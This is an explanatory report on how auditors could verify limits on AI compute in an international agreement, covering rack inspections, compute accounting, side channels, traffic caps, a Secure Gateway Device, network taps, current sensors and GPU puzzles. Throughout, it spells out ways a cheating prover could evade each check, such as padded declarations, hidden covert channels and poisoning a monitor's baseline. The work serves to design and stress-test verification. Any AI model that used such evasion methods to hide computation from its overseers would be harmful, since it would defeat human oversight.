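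But a cable that runs directly between two nodes doesn't pass through a switch. If the network cards at both ends are undeclared too, no attested device will report the link, so someone has to look for it.

### Inspecting the racks

The simplest inspection is to walk along the racks and compare the cables with the declared plan. According to MIRI's analysis, inspectors should be able to check most pods this way. Opening a server interrupts its work, but can reveal an extra network card or an undeclared hard drive. X-rays can show whether a component differs from a known-good sample, which is an established way to find counterfeit electronics. As a last resort, inspectors could take hardware away and dismantle it completely.

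If a fraction *p* of the racks contains a violation, and inspectors examine *n* racks at random and never miss one, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Dismantling ten racks at $4 million each would cost up to $40 million. It would have a 65% chance of exposing a scheme that involved 10% of the racks, but only a 10% chance if the scheme involved 1%. Looking at 300 racks would raise the chance of exposing the smaller scheme to 95%, if the hidden hardware is visible. The analysis leaves open whether even complete dismantling would expose a state that hides devices during manufacture, and its claim that dismantling would deter many attempts rests only on intuition.

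Random sampling works best for finding a hidden network that joins many racks. A single cable between two halves of a cluster touches only two racks, so a sample would probably miss it. Inspectors should examine every place where a cable could cross the boundary, and use random sampling only for the equipment inside.

Between visits, cameras can record anyone who opens a rack or adds a cable, and numbered seals on cabinet doors and unused ports can show whether someone has opened them. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers already use security cameras. For an audit, the cameras would have to be tamper-evident, and inspectors could review the recordings on site so that no images leave the building. Unpredictable visits keep the prover from removing a cable the day before.

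Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at each site, check a random sample against a registry, and use cameras and perimeter controls if chips might move between visits. The count is useful even if inspectors miss a hidden cable, because hidden training also needs chips.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work that the counted chips could have done with the work that the prover can show they did. Only the difference is left for a hidden workload, whatever links it might use. The simplest method that Baker and colleagues describe assumes that the prover ran its declared work efficiently:

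chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

Suppose a prover has 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip can theoretically perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The auditor assumes that efficient work reaches half of this, 1.8 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The prover declares 1.23 × 10²⁴ operations, and the auditor confirms this by rerunning random samples. At the assumed rate, the declared work takes about 683,000 chip-hours, or 95% of the total. The remaining 37,000 chip-hours are enough for 6.6 × 10²² operations. That is more than six times the amount a developer would have to declare under MIRI's proposed agreement, but well below the 10²⁴ it would prohibit.

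This result depends on the assumed utilization. If the prover's engineers secretly reach 60%, the declared work takes only 569,000 chip-hours. The other 151,000 can perform about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, five times as many as the auditor believes are possible. Assuming 60% from the start would correct that underestimate, but an honest prover that manages only 50% could then account for just 79% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help such a prover become more efficient.

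**Inflated declarations** loosen the bound further. Suppose the prover declares that 20% of its operations went to answering repeated questions, when it actually reused stored answers. That frees enough time for another 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A prover could also submit code padded with calculations that don't affect the result, then skip them in practice. The auditor can look for duplicate requests and ask for the model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

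**Recomputation** makes hidden work harder to detect if the auditor estimates the total number of operations from power use. During training, a chip often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. If the declared 1.23 × 10²⁴ operations were a permitted training run, full recomputation would bring the total to 1.64 × 10²⁴. A prover that kept its intermediate results in memory could claim to have recomputed them and use the difference, 4.1 × 10²³ operations, for hidden work. The auditor could forbid recomputation, but that would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so this problem mainly affects agreements that permit some training.

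In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) drop the assumption about efficiency and ask how much hidden work a power meter alone could miss. They define *h* as the declared work as a share of the chip's theoretical peak. At most 1 − *h* of the machine's time is then free for hidden work, and this limit falls as declared use rises. In the example, *h* is only 47%, because real workloads seldom come near the peak. If hidden work could use all the remaining capacity, the cluster could perform 1.4 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, more than the agreement allows.

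A power meter puts only a loose limit on hidden work, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs faster. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of capacity, which is within the normal range for honest training. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy above what honest work could have used.

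If the auditor reran the declared work on its own hardware and knew the prover's clock speed, the bound would fall from 116% to 34%, but no method of measuring that speed is ready for use. The bound would fall to 5.9% if the hidden work also resembled the transformer calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured and the auditor could rule out the low idle power of a cold chip. These figures come from single GPUs of one model, and the researchers have not extended the bound to a whole data center.

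Accounting is therefore strongest when the declared work keeps the chips close to their practical maximum and the auditor knows that maximum. The auditor also has to be sure that nothing bypasses the meters. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Links without a network cable

Two hidden devices can also exchange data through the air, the metal of the racks, the power lines or the cooling water. MIRI's analysis of these side channels lists data rates, some demonstrated by researchers and others estimated by MIRI.

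| Channel | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Radio emissions from ordinary memory chips | 100 kilobits a second through 15 cm of concrete |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kilobits a second over 0.7 m |
| Ultrasound through steel | 17 megabits a second through 6 cm |
| Signals on a power line | 1 kilobit a second with software alone, several megabits with a hidden modem |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits a second (estimate) |

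The steel channel carries about 2.2 MB a second, more than twice the prototype's limit. Blocking such signals completely would be very expensive, so the goal in the analysis is to limit them to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years.

The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without errors:

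*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the rate in bits a second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. An auditor can reduce *C* by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to one kilobit a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some metal enclosures built to US government specifications weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but a rack also needs openings for air, power and cables.

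The proposed defence combines several cheap measures around each group of eight racks:

- a sheet-metal enclosure, with air and cables entering through passages that turn at least two corners;
- a jammer that fills the enclosure with radio noise, and a sensor that knows the noise pattern and can subtract it to look for hidden signals;
- filters on the power cables;
- a transparent tank in which the cooling water falls through air, so that neither sound nor current can follow it out.

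Power lines are the hardest to secure, because commercial filters still let low frequencies through. Across the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group, the remaining signals could carry between 0.64 and 4.3 megabits a second. Scher and Thiergart propose capping ordinary links at one megabit a second, so filters alone might not be enough. According to the analysis, adding noise to each cable, with a sensor that can subtract it, should cut the rate to tens of bits a second per cable.

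It estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. These estimates come from a three-week study, which predicts that the parties to an agreement will want to build and attack a prototype before they trust the design. If time is short, it recommends dealing first with radio emissions and power lines, since these can carry data without any hidden hardware.

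### Sites the auditor does not know about

All these checks require the auditor to already know about the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes recording all traffic in and out of a cluster, explicitly excludes undeclared compute from its scope.

Large sites are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The paper proposes using satellite images and power records to choose places to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well these methods work on smaller sites. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a small building. In the one satellite study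 the paper relies on, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Yet at 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and 100 would do so in less than ten months. In its work on illicit distributed training, MIRI explains that its proposed agreement would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size is far too small for a satellite to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if the owner actively hides the site.

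Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips to their data centers. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then check the location and owner of random samples of chips until the chips are destroyed. These checks would also reveal chips that are missing from a declared site.

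Chips already sold are a greater problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

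## Can the auditor measure without trusting the prover's machines?

Once an auditor knows which cables leave a group of chips, it can put its own equipment on them and no longer has to trust the prover's software to report the traffic honestly. All of these methods still need physical inspection to check that nobody has bypassed or tampered with the equipment. The prover also has a new concern, because a regulator's or rival's device now sits on its most sensitive cables. A device that only caps traffic reveals almost nothing to the auditor, whereas a network tap can let the auditor check which model answered a request.

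### Capping the traffic instead of counting it

If a device on the cable enforces the limit, most of the attestation becomes unnecessary. When the device passes only 1 MB a second, the prover's counters don't matter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that the data can also stay encrypted, because the device only limits its volume.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* extends this idea to a whole data center. Lucid is a startup that develops verification tools. Under its design, the operator divides the chips into pods, each just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. For a model with 6 trillion parameters, a pod would be one rack of 72 GPUs. Three restrictions then apply:

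- A traffic shaper caps each pod's connection at one gigabit (125 MB) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute.
- Pods cannot contact one another directly, and a router sends each request to a pod chosen at random.
- Pods only run models. If a model needs to search the web, a program outside the pod does so and submits the result as a new request.

The cap is far above the 1.4 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for a 72-GPU node. Lucid leaves this margin for requests with many images, which could bring in 30 to 60 MB a second.

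Lucid estimates that secretly training a 60-trillion-parameter model under these restrictions would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. At eight bytes per parameter, the weights and other training state fill 480 TB. A pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the developer has to spread one copy of the model over at least 16 pods, each holding a group of layers.

For every token, the pods pass an intermediate result forward across 15 boundaries and a correction back across the same 15. Each of these 30 transfers is about 8 kB after fourfold compression. The random router delivers only about one in 16 to a pod that holds the right layers, so the developer has to send each one about 16 times. The total is

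30 × 8,192 bytes × 16 ≈ 3.9 MB per token.

A pod limited to 125 MB of traffic a second can process about 32 tokens a second, compared with 12,000 without the limit, a slowdown of about 375 times. Lucid's reference run would normally occupy 32,000 GPUs for three months. With this slowdown, it would occupy 720,000 GPUs for about four years.

This estimate is generous to the cheater in some respects. It assumes compression that researchers have shown only when fine-tuning much smaller models, and without it the slowdown is about 1,500 times. But the design has a serious weakness if the operator decides which pods sit behind which router. The operator could put pods with the same layers behind one router, so every delivery would reach a suitable pod. The slowdown would then fall to about 25 times, and the 720,000 GPUs would finish in roughly 100 days. Lucid therefore calls for pods to be assigned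 to routers at random, with the auditor controlling the assignment and changing it regularly. Moving the training data after each change would take 30 to 70 hours per pod.

The protection is also much weaker for smaller models. With the same formula and layer width, a 12-trillion-parameter model would train only about 75 times more slowly. Training a model that fits in one pod requires no outside traffic. At Lucid's assumed speed, a single pod would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement, in about 40 days. Lucid says its design does not address such runs, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod.

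The auditor must still trust the shapers and routers, and must know that nobody has added hidden network parts or storage to a pod. Shapers are simple enough that each side could build one and install the two in series, so that traffic has to satisfy both. An honest operator also has to do extra computation, because successive messages in a conversation reach different pods and each pod has to process the whole conversation again.

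Nobody has yet built or attacked the complete design, and an AI model generated the appendix with the estimates. Readers can check the arithmetic, but the assumptions about future training methods are less certain.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has built a bandwidth cap on a smaller scale. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its prototype limits the bandwidth of individual trays in a rack using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. They consider the prototype a success but give no figures for its speed or tamper resistance. A DPU controls only the traffic that passes through it, so GPUs joined by a separate fabric such as NVLink could still exchange data freely. The auditor would also have to control the DPU's software, as with a DPU that counts traffic.

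### The Secure Gateway Device

A cap limits how much data can move, regardless of its content. To check what the chips were doing, the auditor needs evidence about that content, which the developer wants to keep secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a compromise called the Secure Gateway Device. The auditor receives hashes of all the data that crosses the data center's boundary, while the developer keeps the data itself. The auditor can later choose any hash and demand the data it was computed from.

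The device would work as follows:

1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through the device, normally in decrypted form.
2. A component called a warden overwrites parts of each packet's header that a sender could use for hidden messages. Choosing between two port numbers for each of 1,000 requests a second, for example, would carry about 10 MB of hidden data a day.
3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
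4. A hash processor computes one hash for each group of packets and sends it to the auditor over a separate optical fiber. Both sides record when it arrives.
5. The prover stores the original data, with a record of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.

Suppose a group contains 150 packets, each carrying one token of output. One prompt produces 120 tokens and the next produces 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the auditor challenges that hash, the prover has to supply both prompts and the corresponding output to a secure verification cluster. The cluster reruns the model and checks whether the result produces the same hash.

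### Why the two sides need not share a trusted processor

The hash processor belongs to the auditor, so the prover may suspect that it secretly sends out customer data. An optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover can calculate the hashes from its own data and check that the processor sent nothing else.

The auditor's processor might still hide a message in the timing of the hashes or in subtle changes to the light. The prover therefore uses a second device to receive the hashes and resend them on its own schedule. The auditor may suspect that this device alters the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the auditor's processor. Each side thus relies on its own processor and monitors the other's.

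Both sides do have to trust the splitters. Cankaya, whose system overview relies on the same principle, explains that the simplest kind is a set of glass fibers with fused cores. Inspectors can examine one under a microscope, and it contains no logic that someone could program to cheat.

The warden also needs random numbers for the header fields it overwrites. If one side chose them, that side could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two. For example, if the prover chose 1011 and the auditor chose 0110, the warden would write 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, giving 1101. Neither side can control the result, and both can check from copies of the output that the warden used it.

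Hashes can still reveal data if there are few possible inputs. If a packet contained one token in a standard template, an auditor could hash the template with each of about 200,000 possible tokens and see which hash matched. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing impractical.

### How many records must the auditor challenge?

Rerunning all of a data center's work would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the auditor checks a random sample. The formula for inspecting random racks applies here too. If the prover has misreported a share *p* of the records, each random challenge misses them with probability 1 − *p*, so for *k* independent challenges

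chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 challenges and 0.1% of records misreported, the chance of a miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The auditor finds at least one misreported record with a probability of about 96%. To choose the sample size for a desired probability of detection *c*, the auditor can rearrange the formula:

*k* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

The auditor would need about 4,600 challenges for a 99% chance of detecting the misreporting. A larger data center with more records would take no more challenges if the misreported share were the same.

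The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict the sample and the replay detects every misreported record. If the replay detected only half of them, 3,200 challenges would have about an 80% chance of catching at least one.

Finding a small amount of important data in a large amount of ordinary traffic is also much harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that 100,000 GPUs could send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A secretly trained 1 TB model would be less than a millionth of that. If the prover disguised the model as ordinary answers and spread it over the year, 3,200 challenges would have only about a 0.25% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3.8 million challenges, or roughly 10,000 a day. This could be manageable, since Cankaya expects automated checks to screen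 millions of workloads daily.

The prover would have to keep the data for as long as the auditor may challenge it. In the worst case, where every token travels in its own 200-byte message, storing a year's traffic from those 100,000 GPUs would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. More efficient formatting would reduce the total considerably and make a hidden model a larger share of the traffic.

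### What could still get out

GPUs can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so the replay has to accept some answers that differ from the expected one. A cheater can hide information in its choice among the acceptable answers, about 0.1 bits per token according to research cited in the paper. Across 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in less than three days without any record failing its check.

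The remedy is to make the replay exact. Many systems already reproduce their output bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. The paper cites DeepSeek's published software as evidence that this can work at scale. The prover would have to record these conditions for every answer. Other channels are much smaller. A prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about one kilobit a day.

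The device also does not prevent hidden training. It makes the results harder to get out, but a developer could train a model in secret and leave it in the data center until the monitoring ends. Detecting this would require compute accounting or taps inside the cluster.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete Secure Gateway Device in hardware, but its individual parts exist, and engineers have tested hardware for cleaning packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. By the paper's estimate, a small demonstration would take a few engineers several months.

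### Taps at the boundary and inside the cluster

Much less traffic crosses the boundary of an AI data center than moves inside it. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 H100 or H200 GPUs serving a large model send out about 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya then allows for 100 times as much traffic, which would require about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost.

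This figure covers materials only. Engineering, guards, storage and the computers that replay the work would cost more. Cankaya is also the lead author of the Secure Gateway Device paper, so the two assessments of feasibility are not independent. But the basic hardware has a working precedent at the German stock exchange, which uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic with precise timestamps.

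Inside the cluster, the cost depends on which network the auditor taps.

| Place | What a tap can reveal | Estimated upfront cost, as a share of the data center | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Prompts, answers and commands | Under 0.01% | Hidden messages in legitimate traffic |
| Storage network | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save weights | 0.3% to 0.5% | Splitting the light may leave too weak a signal |
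| Optical network between GPUs | Gradients and intermediate results | 0.2% to 1.5% | Too much traffic to record in full |
| Copper links within a rack | Data that GPUs in the rack exchange | No estimate | Needs the chip vendor's help and at least a year |

The auditor would probably have to randomly sample the traffic between GPUs. There is too much of this traffic for the prover to store it all for later challenges, so the taps might have to keep the samples themselves. That would make it harder to protect the developer's secrets.

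Taps between groups of chips also miss traffic within each group. Some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 AI chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could happen inside one of them without any data crossing a tap. As manufacturers connect more chips with copper, the auditor may have to rely more on taps at the boundary and the storage network.

### Measuring the current a GPU draws

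An auditor can also measure a chip without connecting to its network. In November 2026, Kimpson published a test that used a sensor clamped around a power cable of an Nvidia H200. The sensor recorded the current about 200,000 times a second over a total of 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work.

Earlier classifiers learned from examples of training, including disguised training. Kimpson instead fitted a model only to the work the operator declared: processing prompts, generating tokens and idling. The software divides the recording into five-second windows and scores each one by how much it differs from the declared work. If three of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold, it raises an alarm.

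This method doesn't need a list of every trick a cheater might try. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 10,000 GPUs raised alarms at that rate, the auditor would receive about 1,100 an hour. The rate is uncertain because the GPU was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It generated tokens for only about half an hour. No false alarms occurred in that time, but this is consistent with a rate as high as six an hour during token generation.

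An alarm also shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor signaled an alarm almost continuously during non-AI calculations, which it could not distinguish from training. Under an agreement, operators would have to declare every kind of work in advance, and auditors would have to record each one.

The baseline is the weakest part of the method, because the prover's own chip produces it. The software uses one set of recordings to fit its model and another to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either is wrong:

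- **Declared work is missing from both sets.** The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The auditor would notice this immediately.
- **Declared work is missing from the first set but present in the second.** The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms on declared work. The auditor could expose this error by running some ordinary training as a test, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of it.
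- **The operator trains while the auditor sets the threshold.** Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds in total, to 340 windows of permitted work cut detection of the best-hidden run from 100% to zero. Declared work still raised no alarm. A test with ordinary training would not expose the problem, since the monitor still flagged more than 99% of that.

The absence of alarms is therefore not evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson concludes that the auditor has to prevent the operator from training during the baseline recordings, and has to test the monitor with work that closely resembles hidden training. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor with a baseline from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

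The results come from one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters. The study did not test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that had defeated earlier classifiers most often. The operator also did not adapt the disguises to the monitor. The study assumes that the operator cannot touch the sensor, so the auditor must guard it.

Ordinary classifiers also make mistakes on an unfamiliar machine. Kimpson applied two published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One had learned from examples of disguised training, and it classified all of the declared prompt processing as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed the best-hidden run.

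### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

The auditor can also test the chip directly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* evaluates puzzles that a GPU has to solve within a time limit. A correct answer arrives late if other work is competing for the same parts of the chip. The auditor itself checks the answer and measures the delay.

Three of the puzzles keep the GPU's processors busy:

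- **Hash puzzles** make the GPU search for an input whose hash falls below a target. They occupy many of the chip's general-purpose processors at once.
- **Matrix puzzles** use the tensor cores, which do most of the calculations in AI models.
- **Delay puzzles** consist of steps that the chip has to perform in order, so their timing is more predictable.

The researchers ran language models alongside these puzzles on Nvidia T4 and H100 GPUs. Larger models generally caused longer delays. But the puzzles are useful only if they run continuously, which consumes power and slows down legitimate work.

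The fourth puzzle tests memory. The auditor fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then sends challenges at unpredictable times. To answer, the GPU must combine a fresh random number with data from many parts of that block. If the prover has moved the block to the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The researchers saw such a delay when they ran a 72-billion-parameter model that did not fit beside the block.

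Between challenges, the memory test uses almost no power and hardly slows the GPU. But it occupies most of the memory, so it suits chips that are supposed to stay unused better than chips that serve customers. A prover could still run a small model in the remaining memory.

The auditor also has to know which GPU answered. A GPU's rounding can identify its hardware model, but not the individual chip. A prover could therefore claim that one H100 is idle, use it to train a model, and forward its puzzles to another H100 that is actually idle. The researchers accept this possibility in their threat model, but it would defeat an audit of a particular chip, much as a relayed attestation would. They have not measured how often the tests give false alarms or miss violations.

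### How these methods compare with attestation

Attestation costs less to set up than most of these methods, because many servers already have a TPM and a processor with a TEE. It also interferes less with the prover's work. The table compares it with the auditor's own measurements and excludes the cost of guards and inspections.

| Method | Cost to the prover or auditor | Readiness | What the auditor learns | Rules it can check |
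|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM or TEE attestation | Mostly engineering time | In commercial use; physical attacks exist | Which software started | Use of approved software |
| Traffic cap | Standard network equipment; less flexible inference | Small prototypes; Lucid's full design untested | Almost nothing | No very large training run across pods |
| Boundary tap with replay | Under 0.01% of the data center for taps, plus storage and replay | Pilot under way | Hashes and the result of each check | Which model ran and for what purpose |
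| Supply-current sensor | No estimate; the test used one sensor per GPU | Tested on one GPU | A pattern of electrical activity | No undeclared kind of work |
| GPU puzzles | No new hardware; lost computing time or memory | Laboratory tests | Response times | Chips or their memory are mostly unused |

A cap that the auditor controls is a more direct way to limit traffic between nodes than an attested counter. It replaces the integrity claim but not the coverage claim, since a second cable would bypass the cap.

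Checking rules about particular models or uses takes more evidence than traffic volumes can provide. A tap with replay could check whether a developer served only approved models, without relying on a chip vendor's signature. But the prover would have to store customers' conversations for possible challenges, perhaps for years, which creates a privacy risk that a traffic cap avoids. Cankaya notes that the legality of keeping such data would vary by case.

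The replay also has to protect both sides' secrets. In Cankaya's system, it happens in an isolated room inside the prover's facility. Each side checks the same data on its own computers, and a result leaves the room only if the computers agree. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace this room, because they let a prover show that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the data. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they mature. Even with these proofs, the auditor would still need taps to establish what the chips had sent and received.

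Practical tests of these methods have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200s. Lucid runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Such testing matters because a state could build a copy of any monitoring system and practise attacks on it in secret.

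The auditor's own equipment will also produce results that nobody can immediately explain. A hash might fail to match because the prover cheated, because a memory error changed one bit, or because the replay software had a bug. Treating every mismatch as a violation could destroy the agreement through false alarms, but a cheater can blame faulty equipment if the auditor accepts every excuse. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for common errors before using it, and to agree in advance how much more the prover must disclose after each unexplained result.
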